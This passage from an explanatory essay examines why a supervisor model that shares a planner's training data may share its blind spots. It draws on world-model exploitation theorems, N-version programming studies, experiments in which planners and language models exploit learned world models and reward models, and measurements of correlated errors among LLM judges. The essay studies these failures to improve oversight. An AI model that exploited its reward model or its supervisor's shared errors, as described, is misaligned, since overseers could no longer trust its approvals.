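This can make the estimates too low. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimates to overestimates because the policy avoids actions with low estimates and so spreads little of the error. Their method outperformed the best existing ones on every control task they tried.

A planner could use the same rule to choose among the thousand plans, ranking each by the lower of its own and the supervisor's scores. The lower of the winner's two scores would then be about 4.0, and its true value would be about 2.4. This reduces the overstatement from 2.29 to about 1.6. About 1.2 of that comes from the shared error, which taking the lower score can't remove because it raises both scores.

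### A world model that is slightly wrong

In the example of the thousand plans, someone has to assume how large the shared error is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a result that needs almost no assumption about its size. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ in the real world, with later rewards counting for less, and let $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be the reward that a world model predicts for it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the model exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

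$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi)$$

A planner that trusted the model would then prefer the policy that is worse in reality.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their ranking by real value, or all the policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

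The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises $\hat{J}$ and lowers $J$, the original policy and the changed one are an exploitable pair. If no policy has such a change, $J$ and $\hat{J}$ always rise and fall together, and the paper proves that they must rank all policies alike. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, because that set is also large enough for the proof to apply.

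The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and it establishes only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The two policies might differ by a negligible amount, or the planner might never find them, although controllers trained in simulators often do find such errors. The paper therefore also asks when larger reversals are impossible. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that a reversal matters only if reality prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ while the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error about the next situation, measured as the greatest difference between the predicted and real probabilities of any set of outcomes. No reversal that matters can occur if the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, is at most

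$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the largest reward available in a single step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A world model with a $\delta$ of 1% is then safe for 11 steps, and one with a $\delta$ of 0.01% is safe for 101. So if a planner learns to look about ten times further ahead, like the one in Alfour's thought experiment, its world model must be a hundred times more accurate to keep the same guarantee. Some models with larger errors will still be safe in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

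A supervisor that relies on the planner's world model will agree with every wrong ranking the model produces. If the supervisor has a different world model, the theorem also applies between the two models, so they must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. People can investigate that disagreement. But the models may both rank another pair wrongly, and the theorem doesn't determine which pair the planner's proposal will come from.

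### Programs written separately

Developers might train the supervisor separately from the planner, hoping to avoid shared errors. Software engineers tried something similar with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs' majority vote decides the output. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new interest in it now that language models have made programs easy to write. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

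Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they usually won't, even if the programmers never communicate. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all programmers who would write a program that fails on input $x$. One randomly chosen program fails with average probability $p = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)]$. Two programs chosen separately both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, and averaging over the inputs gives

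$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(x))$$

The programs fail independently only if the variance is 0, meaning every input is equally hard. Otherwise, they tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

The same calculation applies to models that judge plans. Suppose that a fifth of plans are hard, that half of all models misjudge each hard plan, and that no model misjudges the rest. Each model then misjudges 10% of plans on average. Two separately trained models will both misjudge a quarter of the hard plans, or 5% of all plans. If their errors were independent, they would both misjudge only 1%. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, although neither model influenced the other's training.

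Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this could affect a majority vote among programs. In one of their hypothetical examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal is to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but with coincident failures it takes seventeen. On inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding more programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

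Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more.

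Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, others considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not on the specification. They suggested that testing may remove mistakes unique to one program more easily than shared ones, which would leave a higher proportion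 of shared mistakes in the finished programs. Training a planner and a supervisor on the same feedback might similarly raise the proportion of mistakes they share.

The experiment would have missed a fault shared by all 28 programs, because Knight and Leveson checked the answers of 27 against those of the twenty-eighth, which had already passed several million tests. They acknowledged this but thought such a fault very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their conclusion.

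Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper rejected independence only for one small program written by students, and allowed that a vote among more versions might still be reliable enough.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* later extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods, and found that this lowers the chance of joint failure. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can even fail together less often than independent ones would. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would probably do little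 to prevent common failures. Retraining a supervisor on the planner's data from a new random starting point looks like such a minor difference. It would reduce errors that come from the starting point but not those that come from the data.

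## Experiments with planners that search a learned world model

Researchers can use simulated worlds to measure how much errors from shared data matter. A planner searches a world model learned from recordings, and a simulator then carries out the plan. In most of these experiments, the planner is a search procedure with no knowledge of its own to withhold. The experiments are about model exploitation, where the planner chooses plans that look good only because the world model is wrong about them.

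### Early reports

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a video game where the player dodges fireballs. They trained a world model on these recordings, then trained an agent entirely inside that model. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made their fireballs vanish, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought such tricks were easier to find because the agent could read all of the world model's internal state.

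*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained agents inside a learned model of a Doom game. With almost all randomness removed from the model, its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. An agent trained there survived for 2,086 steps on average in the model but only 193 in the real game, where random moves averaged 210. Adding randomness made the model's errors harder for the agent to exploit, and the best setting raised average survival in the real game to 1,092 steps.

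Kurutach and colleagues (2018) found in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that agents often exploited situations with little training data, and trained several world models to address this. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) reported in *When to Trust Your Model* that combining several models with short imagined sequences was enough to prevent exploitation in their tasks. Short sequences give errors less time to build up, as the safe planning horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* would suggest.

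Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, compared planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone adjusts an input until a network misreads it. In a simulated chemical reactor, their planner produced a plan that broke the pressure limit. They then trained a second network on the same recordings as the world model to recognise familiar sequences, and lowered the score of unfamiliar plans. For a simulated running robot that already had an ensemble of world models, this raised the average reward from 10,955 to 12,967, though results varied widely between runs. They recognised that a planner might also exploit the second network's weaknesses, and chose a type of network that they expected to resist this.

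### Plans that get worse as the search goes on

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often a search finds a good plan and then replaces it with a bad one. In the main task, Wall, an agent must go through a door between two rooms to reach the position shown in a goal picture. The world model, DINO-WM, turns each picture into a list of features and predicts how they will change after a block of five small actions. A plan has five blocks, and its score is the distance between the predicted final features and those of the goal picture, so lower is better.

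The planner uses a standard search called the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 iterations, it returns the distribution's mean as its plan. Tian and colleagues also ran the mean from every earlier iteration in the simulator, starting from the same position.

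The plan's predicted cost fell throughout the search, but the share of the 148 problems it solved peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then dropped to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The planner had a working plan for 122 problems at some point in the search, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. Tian and colleagues could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one on 61 problems, and the failed plan had the lower predicted cost on all of them.

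Differences in predicted cost also became less informative as the search went on. At iteration 10, about 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly based on the model's errors.

Tian and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the model's own predictions. On Wall, they measured how well each candidate sign separated failed plans from successful ones, using AUROC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51. The distance from the predicted ending to the nearest training example scored 0.47, because the search had found plans whose predicted endings looked like real pictures of success. The best of several other novelty measures scored 0.56. Measures of whether the actions were unusually large did slightly better, at 0.61 and 0.63. A supervisor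 that relied only on the predicted ending would therefore have had almost no evidence against these plans, even if it answered honestly.

The problem also occurred outside Wall. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method, seven planners lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%.

### A second answer and a different question

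Tian and colleagues then compared several remedies on Wall. One used an ensemble of the released predictor and four retrained ones, and penalized plans on which the five disagreed. Another, which they call a round-trip check, used a small network trained on the same recordings to infer the action between two successive states. During planning, this network infers actions from the states that the world model predicts, and the planner penalizes the plan if the inferred actions don't match the planned ones.

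| Remedy on Wall | Problems solved by the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the recordings | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the faulty position labels in the data | 82% to 85% |

The faulty labels in the last row explain most of the failures. In the recordings, one unit of action moves the agent two units in the pictures but only one unit in the stored positions. The world model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same mistake. The model therefore predicted only half the agent's true change in position, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

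Each retrained predictor makes a second prediction of where an action leads. It learns from the same wrong positions, so it will probably make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement in the ensemble to penalise. The penalty still helped, presumably because the predictors predicted different outcomes for actions unlike those in the recordings.

The checking network answers a different question, namely which action would explain a given change. A plan may call for a very large push for which the world model predicts only a modest movement. In the recordings, modest movements go with modest pushes, so the network infers a modest push and the mismatch counts against the plan. The network also learned from the faulty data, but its errors don't have to match those of the world model. It also doesn't have to recognise every bad plan. If $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost, $r$ the mismatch and $\lambda$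 its weight, the planner chooses a good plan over a bad one when

$$\lambda\,(r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}) > \hat{c}_{\text{good}} - \hat{c}_{\text{bad}}$$

The difference in mismatch only has to outweigh the world model's mistaken preference.

This works only if the two states determine what the network has to infer. Many different blocks of five actions can lead to the same place, so Tian and colleagues had the network predict only the sum of the actions in each block. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, the network predicted this sum almost perfectly but did no better on individual actions than guessing their average. With a version of the check that compared individual actions, the planner solved 64% of the Wall problems.

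Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Action Verifier* why inferring an action can be easier than predicting its outcome. An action usually changes only a small part of a scene, while a forecast has to get the whole scene right. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that inferring the action has the greatest advantage when the scene has many features, its changes are noisy and labelled data are scarce. They also warn that the inferences become unreliable when a bad forecast produces states unlike any real ones. Their method therefore starts from plausible future states, infers actions that might lead to them, and compares the world model's forecasts for those actions with those states. The robot then tries the action with the largest mismatch and adds the result to its data. This can fill a gap in the shared data, which checking the existing data cannot do.

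The round-trip check would probably miss the blind spot about the heat pump. From the warming predicted for July, a network trained on the winter records would correctly infer that the heat pump was running. The plan and the forecast would therefore match, even though the same gap in the data affects both.

The check also failed to help planners that seldom lost good plans. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, it lowered success from 67% to 52% with one world model and from 92% to 88% with another. On a maze task, it lowered success from 100% to 92%. Tian and colleagues recommend using such planners without the check.

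The developers chose the weight of the penalty for each task from four values, using about 50 separate problems. Success rates on the three main tasks changed by at most four percentage points between the two middle values, so they don't seem very sensitive to the weight. But choosing it required problems on which the developers could execute plans and see whether the plans worked.

### Missed plans and overrated plans

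A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan, in which case a better supervisor would not help. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept three world models fixed and changed only the search. The standard search picks each of the five actions in a block separately, so they tend to cancel each other out. They instead picked one action per block and used it for all five steps. Over 1,188 attempts, failures fell from 135 to 61, so at least 74 of the original failures were avoidable without a better world model.

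The world models may still have contributed to the 55% of failures classed as search errors. Yin and colleagues count any failure that a different search could avoid as a search error, including cases in which the original search went outside the training data and chose a plan that the model overrated.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, used tasks with known solutions to separate the two causes. They called a failure a search failure if the known solution had a lower predicted cost than every recorded plan the search had tried, and a scoring failure if at least one of those plans had an equal or lower predicted cost. On their version of Wall, 19 of 25 failures were search failures. This qualifies the results of Tian and colleagues but doesn't contradict them, because a search can drop a good plan for an overrated one and still miss another good plan with an even lower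 predicted cost.

On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures with DINO-WM were scoring failures. The cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when Jia and colleagues calculated it from what really happened, but only 0.54 when they calculated it from the model's forecasts. The problem was the forecasts rather than the cost, so a supervisor that understood people's goals very well would still have approved bad plans if it had relied on these forecasts.

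More search didn't solve this. A search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. Jia and colleagues took the 30 most relevant segments from recorded demonstrations of 168 new tasks. Executing the average of these segments, without using a world model, solved 127 tasks, while letting a world model pick one of them solved at most 87. Averaging solved only 13 tasks without information about where the robot's hand should end up.

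### A model as judge and as target

Even an unreliable world model may be useful for judging plans that the planner hasn't optimised against it. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. At each of 300 points, they took eight candidate plans from each of three sources and executed them all from the same state. They then compared the world model's ranking of the plans with the real ranking, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

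| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Average real error of the plan the model picked |
|---|---|---|
| A long search that minimises the model's predicted error | −0.03 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose actions that lead to a given goal | 0.28 | 23.0 |

The world model was the same each time. It could rank plans from the other two sources to some extent, but not plans found by searching against its own predictions. The search had already selected for high scores, so the scores could no longer help to rank the plans that remained, much as in the example of the thousand plans. This suggests that a supervisor could share the planner's data and still be useful if, unlike in Christiano's 2022 set-up, its scores were not used to produce the proposals.

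A judge that ranks proposals well also needs good proposals to choose from. The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but those actions ignored the goal, so even its top choice was usually poor. *CriticJEPA* therefore combines goal-directed proposals with searches that stay close to them. It keeps the searches short because most of the real improvement comes early. In one test, ten steps of search lowered the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the real error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

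### Ensembles of reward models

Language models offer a similar test, in which the learned model predicts people's judgements instead of physics. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model acts as the planner and can exploit the reward model's errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied whether using several reward models would prevent this. They pretrained five language models from different random starting points on different samples of the same text collection. They then fine-tuned five reward models from each one, using the same human judgements. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when the researchers used one reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from many,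 models with different pretraining scored that answer much lower than models with the same pretraining did.

Groups of five reward models that differed in pretraining therefore caught more errors than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. In one summarisation test, summaries chosen by the groups with different pretraining beat those of the original system 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the groups that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. A supervisor fine-tuned from the planner's own network resembles a member of a group that differs only in fine-tuning.

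A larger reward model trained on the same human judgements scored these comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a language model that had not been trained on those judgements. It also rated the ensembles higher, but it detected more cases in which further training had made the answers worse. The shared training data had made the first evaluator's scores too high.

No ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers people had judged. Summaries doubled in length under one ensemble, and became shorter and left out numbers under another that rewarded factual accuracy. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training makes the answers so unlike anything people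 have rated that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Later work has made this limit precise. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on a perfect reward if the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share errors, the exploitation persists however many there are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For $J$ equally accurate judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, the number is

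$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.4, five judges are worth 1.9 independent ones and a hundred are worth fewer than 2.5.

Comparing two scores couldn't reveal the shared error in the example of the thousand plans, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no other analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal one either. Suppose judge $j$ gives an answer the score $q + e_j$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e_j$ is the judge's error. For any amount $h$, which may differ from answer to answer,

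$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

Every score is the same whether the answer has quality $q$ or $q + h$, so developers can't tell from the scores which is right. If they use one stronger judge as outside evidence of quality, that judge's mistakes will look like an error shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab propose using two sources of evidence whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

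### From simulated rooms to the open world

These experiments give good evidence that a planner can find errors its world model shares with other models trained on the same data. On Wall, the cause was an ordinary mistake in the records that normal testing did not expose. Better average predictions don't necessarily help. When Tian and colleagues adjusted the world model for TwoRoom, its error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the planner lost 10% of solved problems, up from 7%. The danger may also grow as planners get more choices. Boney and colleagues saw no exploitation in a simple balancing task but clear exploitation with the running robot, which has more joints to control.

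The rates themselves don't carry over to plans for a hospital or an economy. Even with one type of world model and one search method, the share of solved problems that the planner lost ranged from none on PushT to 52% on Wall. All the robot and navigation tasks took place in simulators. Jia and colleagues tested two world models trained on recordings of real robots and found only scoring failures, but they ran the tests in a simulated kitchen, on tasks that mostly involved reaching for a bottle.

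The round-trip check may also be harder to apply outside such tasks. Two positions in a room determine the total movement between them, but many different policies could explain a fall in hospital waiting times, so a network would have little basis for inferring the policy from the result. These planners mostly had no knowledge of their own, so their failures provide no evidence about whether a supervisor would report what a more knowledgeable planner had learned.

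In a simulator, a planner can also try again after a mistake, which might not be possible with the plans that worried Alfour. In two navigation tasks, Yin and colleagues found that the standard planner failed in 179 of 600 attempts after its first plan but in only 33 after it had seen the results and planned twice more. Replanning also nearly eliminated the advantage of the round-trip check on Wall, where the planner, given a second try, solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it.

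## Experiments in which language models check themselves and each other

Language models are closer than those simulated planners to the planner and supervisor Christiano described, because they have learned a great deal and can both propose and judge answers. Researchers can give two models questions with known answers and count how often both are wrong, or have one model check another's answers and count the mistakes it catches.

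### How often errors coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. For each pair, they counted how often the two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard called HELM, 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each, so random picks would match a third of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, random picks would match 13% of the time, and the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

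How often two models give the same answer when both are wrong is a separate measure from error correlation, which is whether they fail on the same questions. Both matter for oversight. Suppose the planner and the supervisor each forecast the temperature a machine will produce in a room, and both are wrong. People can see that something needs investigating if one forecasts 15 degrees and the other 25, but not if both forecast 20.

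Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two kinds of overlap in one measure. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be how often independent models of the same accuracy would. The similarity is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

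For example, suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%. They would choose the same wrong answer in a third of those 9%, so they would agree on 52% of the questions overall. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is the 24 points of extra agreement divided by the 48 points possible, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as complete opposites.

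Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models and two collections of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about five percentage points more matching wrong answers, while coming from the same company was associated with only about two.

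Wrong answer keys could explain some of this, because two accurate models would both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause, but they didn't settle what is. The trend is a problem for Christiano's proposal, because a supervisor has to be about as capable as the planner to understand its plans. If capable models tend to make the same mistakes, the two could share many blind spots even if nobody trained them together.

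### A panel of nine judges

A developer who distrusts a single supervisor might use several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families (lines of related models, such as GPT or Llama). The models labelled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

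The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same formula that Afrin and Shihab used for panels, nine such judges are worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. People differed more in their errors. Ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent judges, depending on the data set.

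The majority vote was right on 72% of the pairs. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge did as well as the panel on this data set and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9%). Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, the average correlation between their errors rose to 0.46.

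Eckhardt and Lee's work on separately written programs suggests that such overlap arises partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Kohli tried to account for this by sorting the sentence pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. Difficulty could explain more, since the pairs that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models. On ambiguous pairs, the majority label may also be no better than the models' answer. These two problems don't explain the whole shortfall, because even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

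### Supervisors from another family

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing the second model from a different family reduces false agreement. They used 15 open models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. They recorded whether each model's text output accepted each claim. They also fitted linear formulas, called probes, to each model's activations to predict which claims were true.

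With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for false agreement explains why the lower correlation helped so little. For the three families with more than one model in the study, the table splits the results for the first kind of probe into the overlap expected by chance and the extra overlap from correlated errors.

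| Share of false claims | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Extra overlap from correlated errors | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Both probes accept the claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Correlated errors caused only half of the false agreement, so reducing their contribution by about a fifth lowered the false agreement rate by only about one percentage point. The rate for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer could therefore gain much more by measuring particular pairs than by choosing a supervisor from a different company.

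The probes also did better than the models' text outputs. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did, both outputs accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for the first kind of probe. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors, so the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The activations therefore contained evidence against some false claims that both models accepted in their text outputs, and those were probably cases of withheld knowledge rather than shared blind spots. However, the researchers fitted the probes to correct labels and gave the text outputs no such help. A second model's probe also caught only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

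Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they might ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. In the adjusted text outputs, this check caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the data set. But it can't catch models that consistently accept a false claim and reject the true one. Two models trained only on winter runs of the heat pump will say that it warms the room in July and deny that it cools the room, so they will pass the check.

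Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both probes had accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data sets but only about 0.65 on new ones. Using both models' activations worked no better than using only those of the more informative model. Ordinary truth probes, trained on labels for truth rather than shared error, did better on the familiar data sets, with an AUROC of 0.90. A better truth probe therefore seems to be the best way to find errors that two weak probes share.

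### Judges that favour their own mistakes

In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the models judged claims that none of them had written, whereas a supervisor judges a planner's proposals. Earlier research had found that language models tend to prefer their own answers, and Goel and colleagues tested whether this preference extends to answers from other models that make similar mistakes. Nine judge models marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The answering models also took a multiple-choice version of the same questions, for which the researchers had a key.

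Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues describe a simple way this can happen even when the judge has no preference for a familiar style. A judge that compares each answer with the one it would have given will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and will reject a right answer to any question it gets wrong. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A supervisor that judged this way would tend to reject a stronger planner's best ideas and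 approve the errors the two models share.

Similarity is also linked to how much one model can learn from another's judgements, which matters because the supervisor's answers help to set the planner's reward. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller models already trained on the task. The larger model gained more on tasks where its initial mistakes differed more from the smaller model's, even after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. They caution that these are correlations. To show that similarity itself reduces the gain, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

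### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a check improves the answers that people end up with. They define verifier gain as

$$\text{gain} = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - \Pr(\text{correct})$$

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, perhaps because it would have made many of the same mistakes, the gain falls to 9 points. A verifier's accuracy can be a poor measure of this gain. If 95% of the answers are correct, a verifier that accepts all of them is 95% accurate but produces no gain.

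The gain also roughly equals the improvement from asking the first model for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues confirmed this by running the process with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question. The definition assumes that the first model doesn't learn from the verifier's decisions, so it doesn't cover a planner that learns to exploit its supervisor.

One study tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Verifiers read a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and gave a verdict. The gain from verification was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked other models in their family, and largest when they checked models from other families.

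The strongest models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues think this is because training in reasoning has taught them to check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older families. A second check by the same model then finds few further mistakes, and those that remain are probably ones the model has trouble recognising. As models got better at solving problems, they accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or by models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

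Even among pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

However, the comparison between families doesn't hold accuracy constant. A model that checks itself is exactly as good at the task as the model it checks, but when a strong verifier checks models from other families, those models are usually weaker and make more errors for it to catch. Some of the advantage of using a verifier from a different family may therefore come from its greater ability. Lu and colleagues also use "family" loosely, counting a model before and after its final stage of training as two families even though both versions went through the same initial training.

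The gains also depended on the task. Checking helped most on mathematics and on puzzles like Sudoku, where a solution is much easier to check than to find. It helped less on questions of fact, where a verifier needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. Plans often need both kinds of checking. A supervisor can check the arithmetic in a heating plan, but it can't check the claim that a heat pump warms a room in July unless it has learned what the pump does in summer.

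### Juries that answer for themselves

In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), each juror model solves the problem itself without seeing the answers it is checking, and the answer that most jurors give wins. Qwen3-235B first produced twelve answers to each problem, and several methods then chose among them. The jury consisted of Qwen3-235B and three models from other families. The table gives the share of problems with a correct final choice for one high-school mathematics competition and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

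| Method of choosing | Competition mathematics | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B scores its own answers | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Most common of the twelve answers | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Jury of four models | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Always choosing a correct answer if there is one | 56.7% | 53.0% |

The jury found every available correct answer on the competition problems, but there were only 30 of them. On the science questions, it was not clearly better than taking the most common answer. Qwen3-235B did worst on both sets when it scored its own answers.

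The jurors' errors were still far from independent. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. By the formula for panels, four attempts by one model are equivalent to 1.3 independent attempts, and four models from different families are equivalent to only 1.7 independent models.

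A jury can do well despite this because its members often make different mistakes. Let $\theta$ be the share of models that get a given problem wrong, and let $s$ be the chance that a model in error gives the most popular wrong answer. Then the chance that $M$ models all agree on that answer is

$$\Pr(\text{all agree on the same wrong answer}) = s^M\, \mathbb{E}[\theta^M]$$

With two models and $s = 1$, this is Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs that fail together, which gave 5% in the earlier example of two models that misjudge the same hard plans. If $s$ were 0.5, the models would give the same wrong answer in 1.25% of cases.

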